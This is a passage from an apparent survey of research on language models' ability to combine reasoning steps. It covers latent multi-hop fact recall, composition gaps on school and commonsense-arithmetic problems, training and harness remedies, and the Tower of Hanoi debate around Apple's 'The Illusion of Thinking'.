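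The results for Gemini are less certain because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's answer, limiting the response to 20 tokens and marking any response that contained reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the reasoning appearing in its response. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%, partly because Gemini still did so badly on four-hop questions. The workaround may also have lowered the scores because it was unusual.

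Newer models do not always do better. Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six months later. The reason is unknown. Developers may not try to improve latent reasoning, since their models can usually write out the steps. A change that improves a model in other ways could also make it worse at latent reasoning.

### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned the prediction into questions on Manifold, a prediction-market website. One was whether by 2026 a model could add the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The answer is 92 + 76 = 168. Both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts.

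Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, element 82. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts.

Greenblatt judged the prediction wrong and thought both questions should resolve to yes. This is clearly right for the easier question. Whether the harder one should resolve to yes depends on a single model and on how much help the prompt is allowed to give.

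The two questions differ in a way that matters for depth. In the easier one, the model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. The harder one has another lookup that cannot start until the sum is ready. Greenblatt wrote larger sets of both kinds:

| Task, without written reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

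Either model can easily name an element from its atomic number when that is the whole task. Adding it as a step that depended on an earlier result lowered Opus 4.5's score by 78 points and Gemini's by 53. The two models' scores were close when the lookups could be done in parallel but far apart when one lookup needed the result of another.

### Small models that barely learn two hops

Despite Gemini's scores, training on a large amount of text may not be enough to produce this skill. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of text, and found that the skill appeared late, if at all, in these smaller models.

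The test consists of seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more each introduce another person, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to complete the last one, "Bob was born in the year of". A model that picks one of the three years at random is right 33.3% of the time.

Nearly every model scored within five points of that. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. All the models scored at least 99% in a test of similar length that stated the birth year directly, so the second hop caused the low scores.

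The limits of the transformer architecture probably don't explain these failures. The theorem about one-layer transformers applies to a layer of realistic size only when the lists have thousands of entries. The lists in these tests have three, and the 8-billion-parameter models have 32 layers. Most of the 64 models used one of three alternatives to the standard transformer that keep a running memory of the text, and these models failed too.

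Allen-Zhu points to the training text, which may give a model little reason to learn latent two-hop reasoning, and recommends adding simple examples of it early in training. The study also tests models before the later stages of training, and Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill.

There is some evidence that language models can combine facts given in the prompt without written reasoning. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of the relevant facts, so it only had to follow entries from one table to the next. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. Llama 3 8B, which is no bigger than Allen-Zhu's largest models but was trained on far more text, also had some success in Balesni and colleagues' test with both facts in the prompt. So the failure in Allen-Zhu's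 models reflects their size and training rather than a ceiling for language models in general.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

One possible cause is the order in which a network stores its facts. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the first fact in a chain is in layer 20 and the second is in layer 10, the model computes the intermediate answer after it has already passed the layer where it could use that answer to retrieve the second fact. Writing the intermediate answer down avoids this problem.

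Balesni and colleagues doubted that the order of facts across layers fully explained the failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. They suspected that a network represents "Hay" differently when it is the answer to one question than when it is the subject of the next, so the output of the first lookup does not work as input to the second.

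Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. The model learned all the single facts, but its training included combined questions about only some of them. It could later answer new combined questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed, no matter how long it was trained.

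In both cases the lower layers had found the intermediate answer by layer five, and the difference arose later. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, but a combined question requires them to do the second lookup.

To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the network's final state from its state at layer five with a linear formula. The formula was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass an answer on. It was much less accurate for combined questions.

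They then made the network run through the same layers twice, a design called a looped transformer. This let the second lookup use the layers that had learned the facts, and the model succeeded on the kinds of question it had failed before. Extra training that taught the upper layers to use facts in the right form also helped a lot.

Larger models trained on ordinary text follow the order of the hops less closely. In their work on layer-order inversion, Liu and colleagues used a technique that translates a network's internal states into words. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer at about layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate answer at about layer 6. The model therefore does not always work through one hop at a time. The wording of the whole question seems to be able to call up a likely answer directly, which may be how some shortcuts work.

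Liu and colleagues found that when a model failed despite knowing every fact, either it had recalled the later facts only weakly in that context, or the right answer had not become stronger than the intermediate ones in the upper layers. Their models had 6 and 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' was much smaller, so the leading models may fail for other reasons. But these findings explain how developers could share a weakness without a fixed ceiling. Any developer who trains a standard transformer mostly on separate facts may encounter the weakness, and can try to repair it with different training or a different arrangement of layers.

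### Models released in 2026

Latent reasoning, measured over many kinds of task, improved steadily but slowly until the middle of 2026. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended Greenblatt's research to 43 sets of tasks and 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure had doubled roughly once a year, though the data are consistent with a doubling time anywhere from five and a half months to almost two years.

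The tasks include mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, so the results reflect more than multi-hop reasoning. Ward and colleagues note that the same kind of measure doubles about twice as fast on software tasks when models write out their reasoning. They attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to this written reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, was a much larger step. One set of questions compares it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The shortest is about the inventor who gave Belgrade's international airport its name. The model has to count the letters in that surname and give the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to work out first. If finding the inventor, counting the letters and naming the element are one step each, the results are:

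| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

On this question, Astra's 50% depth is between five and six steps, while Sol's is below three. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any attempt. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might skip some steps and guess. But Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew, which would not happen if it always ignored the beginning. The table covers only one chain of facts, with 20 or 50 attempts at each version. Across all 24 questions in the comparison, Astra never did worse than Sol.

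Astra also got every question right in a separate lookup test with chains of up to ten hops, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. A rough estimate on Ward and colleagues' tasks puts Astra's time horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in ten of the sets, and the calculation had to assume that it would fail on untested, harder tasks.

The cause of the jump is disputed. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that looping would help because a second run through the same layers gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact. OpenAI instead credits the model's greater general ability. If the company is also right that its models' depth is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, most of the improvement came from using the available depth better.

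### How far developers differ

These results do not fit a fixed ceiling. Scores on Greenblatt's two-hop questions rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro in under three years, and Astra has since managed chains of four and five steps. Models from every developer tested share a limit only in a looser sense, in that they lose accuracy as the chain grows and do far better when they can write out the steps.

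The gap between developers depends heavily on which facts the questions use. On Greenblatt's full set of two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro led Opus 4 by 29 points. On a subset with more familiar facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini fell to 53%. Part of Gemini's lead may therefore have come from better knowledge of obscure prize-winners. That probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because Gemini was also far ahead on questions that required adding two facts and using the sum to identify an element.

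Shortcuts can make different developers' models look more alike than they are. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models answering questions about long texts relied on the evidence for each hop. Across 16 models and 216 questions, the spread in multiple-choice scores grew from 13.9 to 59.2 points.

The results for Astra come only from OpenAI's models. If looping made the difference, other developers could adopt it and may soon catch up. Until someone gives the same questions to the newest models from Google and Anthropic, it will be unclear whether the limit has moved for the industry or only for OpenAI.

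## Tests that compare single steps with their combination

When a model can write out its reasoning, the limits on a single pass through its layers matter much less. A composition gap could still remain, because the model has to get each step right within a longer problem that has more distractions. Researchers have found large gaps in small models and in some kinds of combination. The gaps tend to be narrower in larger models, and they also shrink when a model has more room to reason or has practiced on similar combinations. These results look more like a weakness that developers can repair than a fixed ceiling, but almost none of the tests include the newest models.

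### Pairs of school problems

In October 2024 Hosseini and colleagues published Compositional GSM, which they built from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. In one pair of problems, the first is to find how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands if 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live there, and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second problem, where Peter's locker holds X cubic inches and is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. The model has to find the volume of Timothy's locker, which is 48 cubic inches.

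Measured against the product of the two separate accuracies, the gap was much larger in small and cheap models:

| Family | Larger model | Gap (points) | Smaller model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |

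Memorised answers did not explain the gaps, because most models did about as well on single problems with a changed number as on the originals. Some models solved the first problem less often when a second one followed it, although the first did not depend on the second. Even after solving the first problem, models did worse on the second than when it was given alone.

Some training methods widened the gap. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on ordinary GSM8K problems, its scores on single problems and on pairs both rose at first. With more training, the single-problem score kept rising while the score on pairs fell.

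GPT-4o had almost no gap left in 2024, so the test can reveal little about stronger models. Nobody appears to have published scores for current models.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Researchers at Apple published a better-known test, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in the same month. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, by 0.3% to 9.2% according to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added clauses that made the problems harder.

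The largest drops came from clauses that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, models subtracted the smaller ones from the total. BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* reports a drop of 65% for some models and 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The Apple researchers concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) starts from this result and looks for the parts of a network responsible for such errors. But ignoring the kiwis' size takes no extra step, so this test measures resistance to distraction more than the ability to combine steps.

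The evidence from the changed numbers is also weaker than it first seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that part of the study on 20 of the models and accounted for the similarity between versions of the same problem. Only eight models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the Apple researchers had reported, which accounted for half of the significant drops. Small drops are hard to detect with only 100 original problems as a baseline, so some of the other 12 models may have had one too. The re-analysis did not cover OpenAI's models or the problems with irrelevant clauses.

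*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an online article, tests how irrelevant clauses affect GPT-4o and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, a language model wrote new ones, but many of the added clauses turned out to be relevant. Two auditors each removed the questions they found faulty. On the remaining questions, none of the three models had a drop in accuracy distinguishable from zero. The auditors often disagreed, one keeping 12% of the questions and the other 36%, and such heavy filtering could hide a small effect. But if truly irrelevant clauses had greatly reduced GPT-4o's accuracy, the remaining questions should have shown some sign of it.

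### Common sense joined to arithmetic

*AgentCoMa*, which Alazraki and colleagues presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, uses questions that combine two different kinds of step. A typical question lists 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical tools. The model must pick out the electrical items and then add 1 + 3 + 1 to get 5. The test also covers each step separately. One question asks only which items are electrical, and the other names them and asks for the total.

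The researchers tested 61 models with public weights on 180 questions, and every model could reason in writing. The 16 models they chose as representative got both separate steps right on 80% of questions on average, but got the combined question right on 51%, a gap of 29 points. The average gap across all 61 models was 27 points.

People showed no such gap. Forty-five crowdworkers without calculators got both separate steps right 78.9% of the time and the combined question right 82.8% of the time. Different people answered the separate and combined versions of each question, which may explain why the first figure is lower. Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on the combined questions, scored 73.3% on them, although it beat people on both separate steps.

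An average gap cannot show whether the weakness persists as models improve. Grouping the paper's results for individual models gives a clearer picture:

| Group of models | Number | Both steps right separately | Combined question right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 billion parameters | 28 | 58.6% | 31.1% | 27.5 |
| 12 to 42 billion | 22 | 79.8% | 51.1% | 28.7 |
| 70 to 141 billion | 11 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 22.5 |
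| No special reasoning training | 30 | 73.0% | 45.5% | 27.5 |
| Trained on written reasoning | 14 | 72.9% | 46.5% | 26.4 |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | 17 | 67.0% | 40.3% | 26.7 |

The gap in percentage points understates how much size helps, because a model that rarely gets both steps right can only have a small gap. As a share of the questions on which models got both steps right, the gap falls from 47% in the smallest models to 36% in the middle group and 26% in the largest.

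The gap differed a good deal between developers. It was 17 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 22 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 41 for OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI. It did not consistently shrink or grow in newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, from 2025, got both separate steps right more often than the 2024 Qwen2.5 7B (81.1% against 73.9%) but did slightly worse on the combined questions. The gap therefore grew from 22 to 31 points. Among Google's small Gemini models, the gap by the product measure shrank from about 25 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 15 for its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

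Alazraki and colleagues also tested several OpenAI models on an early set of 60 questions. By the product measure, GPT-4o had no gap and o3-mini had a gap of about 5 points. With so few questions, each score could easily be off by 10 points, so these results cannot establish that the gap had closed.

Reasoning training made almost no difference on average. DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B, trained on written reasoning from its R1 model, had the same 17-point gap as Llama 3.3 70B. The test may understate what reasoning models can do, because it stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens. Alazraki and colleagues considered this more than enough for two easy steps, but reasoning models often write much more.

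Khandelwal and Pavlick found a larger benefit from reasoning models on other tasks. When the models got every separate hop right, GPT-4o still failed 49% of the combined questions, while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed 18%. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek, whose ordinary model failed 41% and whose reasoning model failed 31%. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same generation, so the difference probably includes the benefit of writing out the steps, which all the models in *AgentCoMa* already had.

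### Why the mixture is hard

The same models had almost no gap when both steps were of the same kind. On MultiArith, which chains two simple sums, the average gap was under one point. On Bamboogle, a set of two-hop factual questions by Press and colleagues, the models got both hops right separately 53% of the time and the combined question right 52%. More than 80% of their failures on Bamboogle involved a hop they could not answer on its own. So these models can pass a result from one step to the next, at least when they write it down, and their trouble in *AgentCoMa* comes from the particular mixture of step types.

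One error by Llama 3.3 70B illustrates the problem. A fitness app awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked only which events qualify, the model correctly excluded basketball, because a match has two teams of five. In the combined question, it reasoned that a basketball session could include several matches and awarded four extra medals. It carried this result into the arithmetic correctly, but the total was wrong because it had reasoned less carefully about basketball in the longer question.

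Alazraki and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. To check whether longer questions caused it, they added the unneeded numbers to the commonsense questions. This lowered accuracy on those questions by about 7 points on average across the 16 representative models, roughly a quarter of the gap. Accuracy fell more in small models, including an 18-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers think the main cause is a shortage of similar problems in the training data. The combined questions scored lower than the separate steps on a statistical measure of how familiar a text is to a model. The researchers also identified which neurons (individual units in the network) contributed most to each answer in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined questions shared 39% of these neurons with the arithmetic questions but only 3% with the commonsense ones. The model seems to treat the whole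 question as a sum and neglect the judgement that should come first. This evidence is indirect, because nobody trained a model on more mixed questions to see whether the gap closed. If the explanation is right, models from different developers share the weakness because their training data all have too few of these problems.

### Combining dated facts

A model can also appear to fail at combining facts because its knowledge of them is unreliable. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks for each fact in several wordings. It counts a combined question only if the model gives the right answer every time and also answers each part of the question correctly on its own. The usual check, which asks about each part only once, overstated the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model.

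The 390 questions from Yu and colleagues each combine 2 to 11 dated facts from history. In some, the model must put events in order, such as the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. In others, it must identify which events came after a given one or fell between two others. Yu and colleagues call the number of facts the depth of the question. But a model can look up the dates in any order, so a question with eight facts does not contain eight dependent steps, and the results do not give a 50% depth.

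The researchers compared six small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four kinds of training:

- Base models had learned only to predict text. They knew too few of the facts reliably for any test of combination.
- Two models had further training based on human preferences. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, failed 12% of the questions that combined two facts.
- DeepHermes 3 had learned to imitate written reasoning, and failed 47%.
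- Qwen3 8B had practised with rewards for correct final answers, and failed none.

The last three models knew the separate facts about equally well, so a test of knowledge would not have distinguished them. With more facts, all the models failed most questions. With eight facts, Qwen3 and DeepHermes failed every question that counted, though there were only 11 for Qwen3 and 15 for DeepHermes. The kind of question also mattered. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of the questions about what came after a given event and 92.9% of those asking for a complete ordering.

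Much of this failure came from the instructions. The prompt allowed only one to four short sentences of reasoning, and the model had to finish within 512 tokens, which left little room to look up and compare eight dates. When the researchers let Qwen3 write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, it correctly answered 23 of 32 questions it had previously failed. Its failure rate no longer rose with the number of facts (28.6% for four facts and 23.1% for eight). The failure rate on complete orderings fell to 4%, but the model still failed 53% of the questions about what came after a given event.

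Yu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was largely how much the model could compute while generating its answer. They also checked 251 failures from the original test and judged that 28% had substantially correct reasoning and failed because of the scoring or format. The steep collapse in the title therefore applies mostly to small models that have to answer briefly. The failures that remain with long reasoning are better evidence of a composition gap, but they come from one model and a few dozen questions.

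### The missing frontier models

None of these studies measures the composition gap in a current frontier model. *AgentCoMa* appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2025 and earlier. *Composition Collapse* used only small models with public weights. The newest model from a leading company in any of the tests is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Its results concern irrelevant clauses.

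The gap could therefore have closed in frontier models without these studies detecting it. GPT-4o's results on paired school problems and the narrower gaps in large models suggest that it has at least shrunk. But *AgentCoMa* shows that a gap can be undetectable on one kind of combination and large on another, so a good score on chained arithmetic would not show that the gap has closed for other kinds.

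### Training on whole answers

Yu and colleagues tested whether training could narrow the gap in Qwen2.5 7B. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the ones that earn a reward, mainly for a correct final answer. The table gives the share of questions that the model failed although it knew every fact:

| Number of facts in the training questions | Failed with 4 facts | Failed with 6 facts | Failed with 8 facts |
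|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6, with heavier training | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with heavier training | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The model's knowledge of the separate facts barely changed, so it had become better at combining them. Failures on questions with eight facts remained common until training included questions of that size, then fell by half. That drop is hard to reconcile with an architectural ceiling at eight facts. Practice on smaller combinations did little for larger ones, so a developer who trains on problems up to a certain size may find a new apparent limit just beyond it.

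After training to imitate written solutions to questions with two and four facts, the model failed 76.9% of the four-fact questions, more than before the training. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to the same questions, cut failures to 24.5%. It had no such advantage in *AgentCoMa*, but the models there had not been trained on that test's mixture of common sense and arithmetic.

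*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found smaller benefits on older tests of compositional generalisation. One of these tests, SCAN, asks a model to translate commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a series of actions. In the hardest version, the model is trained on short series and tested on longer ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.9% after learning to copy correct answers, and 23.4% after then receiving reinforcement learning that scored whole answers. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 18.4% to 22.7%. Gains on the other tests were mostly between one and four points.

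Fu and Liu then let the Llama model try each long SCAN command ten times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The version trained only to copy answers now solved 23.8% of the commands, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 24.4%. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had added very few new ones. That still helps a user who asks only once, but about three quarters of the long commands remained unsolved with either method.

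### Breaking the problem up outside the model

Another remedy changes the harness, the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. Most harnesses put everything that has happened so far into the model's input, which keeps growing. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that keeps a long text outside the model. The main model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model and combines the answers. Each copy gets only a short, familiar problem, even when the whole task is longer than anything in training.

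The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, both with and without this harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, performance on the long versions rose with performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. Some tasks could be solved by writing a program that works at any length, but for others, such as labelling thousands of short passages by meaning, the fresh copies had to read the passages.

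The benefit was much smaller when the new tasks required a different way of dividing the work. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B in the harness only from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 examine sample tasks from each benchmark and design practice tasks that could be divided in the same way. Training on successful solutions to these practice tasks raised the average to 58.5. The model still needed practice with each way of dividing a problem, but that practice could come from easier, artificial tasks.

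Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring a composition gap. They picked 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, revealing each task only after the model had solved the one before. Multiplying the success rates gives an expected completion rate of 90%, but the model finished 55.2% of the chains, a gap of about 35 percentage points. The expected rate is probably a little high because the researchers chose tasks on which the model had done well. The model also did not need the answer to one task to work out the next. The loss therefore came from handling several tasks in one growing record, not from failing to use an intermediate result.

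Further training taught the model to solve one task and then hand the remaining ones to a fresh copy of the whole harness. It then finished 77.5% of the chains, which cut the gap to about 13 points. Without this training, telling the model to hand over the remaining tasks lowered its score to 47.2%. The study includes a recent frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, only as a reference line for the long tasks, so it does not show whether such a model would lose as much on the chains or gain as much from the training.

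## Tests that lengthen the chain of steps

To measure how long a chain of steps a model can follow, researchers keep a task's rules fixed and add more steps. Two-step tests show only how much accuracy a model loses when it combines steps. In most of the longer tests, accuracy eventually falls to almost zero. This drop may reflect a limit on reasoning or only small errors adding up. Models differ greatly in how many steps they can handle before it occurs.

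### Apple's four puzzles

Six researchers at Apple ran the best-known experiment of this kind for *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted an alternative to mathematics benchmarks, because models may have seen the problems in training. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but models did worse, possibly because their training data included some of the 2024 problems. The researchers chose four puzzles whose length they could adjust:

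- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n disks has to move from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** A row has n red checkers on one side of an empty space and n blue ones on the other, and they must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
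- **River Crossing.** A small boat has to carry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, to counterparts that answer without long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move.

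The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the largest ones.

The reasoning models at first wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although most had plenty of their token budget left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The researchers took this as a sign that these models cannot use extra computation on hard problems.

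For Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the researchers also gave the model an algorithm that solves the puzzle, so it only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because finding a solution should take more work than following one.

The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. The researchers suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. A limit measured on one puzzle may therefore be of little use in predicting the limit on another.

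### What the number of moves alone predicts

Some of the collapse in Tower of Hanoi is simple arithmetic. Ten disks need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. Under the p^N formula, a model that is right 99.9% of the time on each move therefore solves the puzzle with probability 0.999^1,023, or about 36%. The same formula gives these success rates for other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
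|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.01% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 4% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. If a model has a 0.999 probability of getting each move right, its success rate falls from 77% with eight disks to 2% with twelve. A graph of success rate against number of disks therefore shows a steep drop, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

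Because each added disk doubles the number of moves, counting disks also hides progress. Cutting the error rate per move tenfold makes the 50% depth about ten times as long in moves but adds only 3.3 disks. If a model's per-move accuracy p improved from 0.999 to 0.9999, the puzzle size at which it fails half the time would rise from about nine disks to about thirteen.

But the models in Apple's study did worse than this formula predicts. If "almost always" solving five disks means 95% of the time, p^N predicts 66% success at eight disks, but almost none of the solutions Claude considered in its reasoning at that size were correct. Errors also came early, with the first wrong move at eight disks typically around move 40 of 255. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve. If per-step accuracy were the same at every size, the first error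 would not come sooner in a larger puzzle.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that needs no breakdown of reasoning. They study repetitive tasks, a class that includes arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. Small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism add up as the task gets longer, and the model chooses a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly. In a simple case of their formula, with two directions in which the error can grow,

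accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise in the model. A model with 95% accuracy at 31 moves would then have about 4% at 255 moves, against 66% under p^N. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a steady accumulation of noise can produce a very sharp drop.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 well on most tasks but failed completely on one. They found that p^N fitted poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the other two models on every task, so accuracy did not fall at the same length for all three.

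If their formula is right, longer chains are harder to reach than p^N suggests, because quadrupling the length requires cutting r to one-sixteenth of its value. But better models or prompts can still lower r, so the formula does not imply a fixed ceiling.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The Apple paper drew objections within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the Apple paper had mistaken practical constraints for failures of reasoning.

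One objection was that the required answers were too long for the models' output limits. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so listing the moves for 13 disks would take more than 80,000 tokens, over the 64,000 limit. Models sometimes stopped early and gave the answer's length as the reason. An early version, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, stated that the Hanoi tests systematically exceeded the output limits at the reported failure points.

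That was wrong, and Lawsen concedes in the revised comment that most models failed before nine disks. At ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, well within the limit. The Apple researchers replied that the first wrong move usually came long before the end of the list, which a token limit cannot explain. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. Lawsen still suspects that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write. This may explain some of the drop in reasoning effort, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the start.

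Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The Apple researchers had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and had counted models as failing when they did not solve them. The researchers dropped these cases but stood by their conclusion, because the models they tested had already failed at three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models can therefore produce a method that works for any number of disks, but they may only be recalling it, since programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks. The Apple researchers excluded tools because they wanted to know whether models could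 carry out the steps themselves.

The program is just as good as the long list for a user who wants the puzzle solved, but the two give different evidence about a ceiling. The list tests how many steps a model can carry out without an error, and the program tests whether it can describe the steps.

The Apple researchers also tested whether randomness caused the failures. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, it did slightly worse. At eight disks it solved none of the puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it chose partly at random. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not the build-up of errors, because the most likely token can still be wrong.

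### Solving the puzzle a few moves at a time

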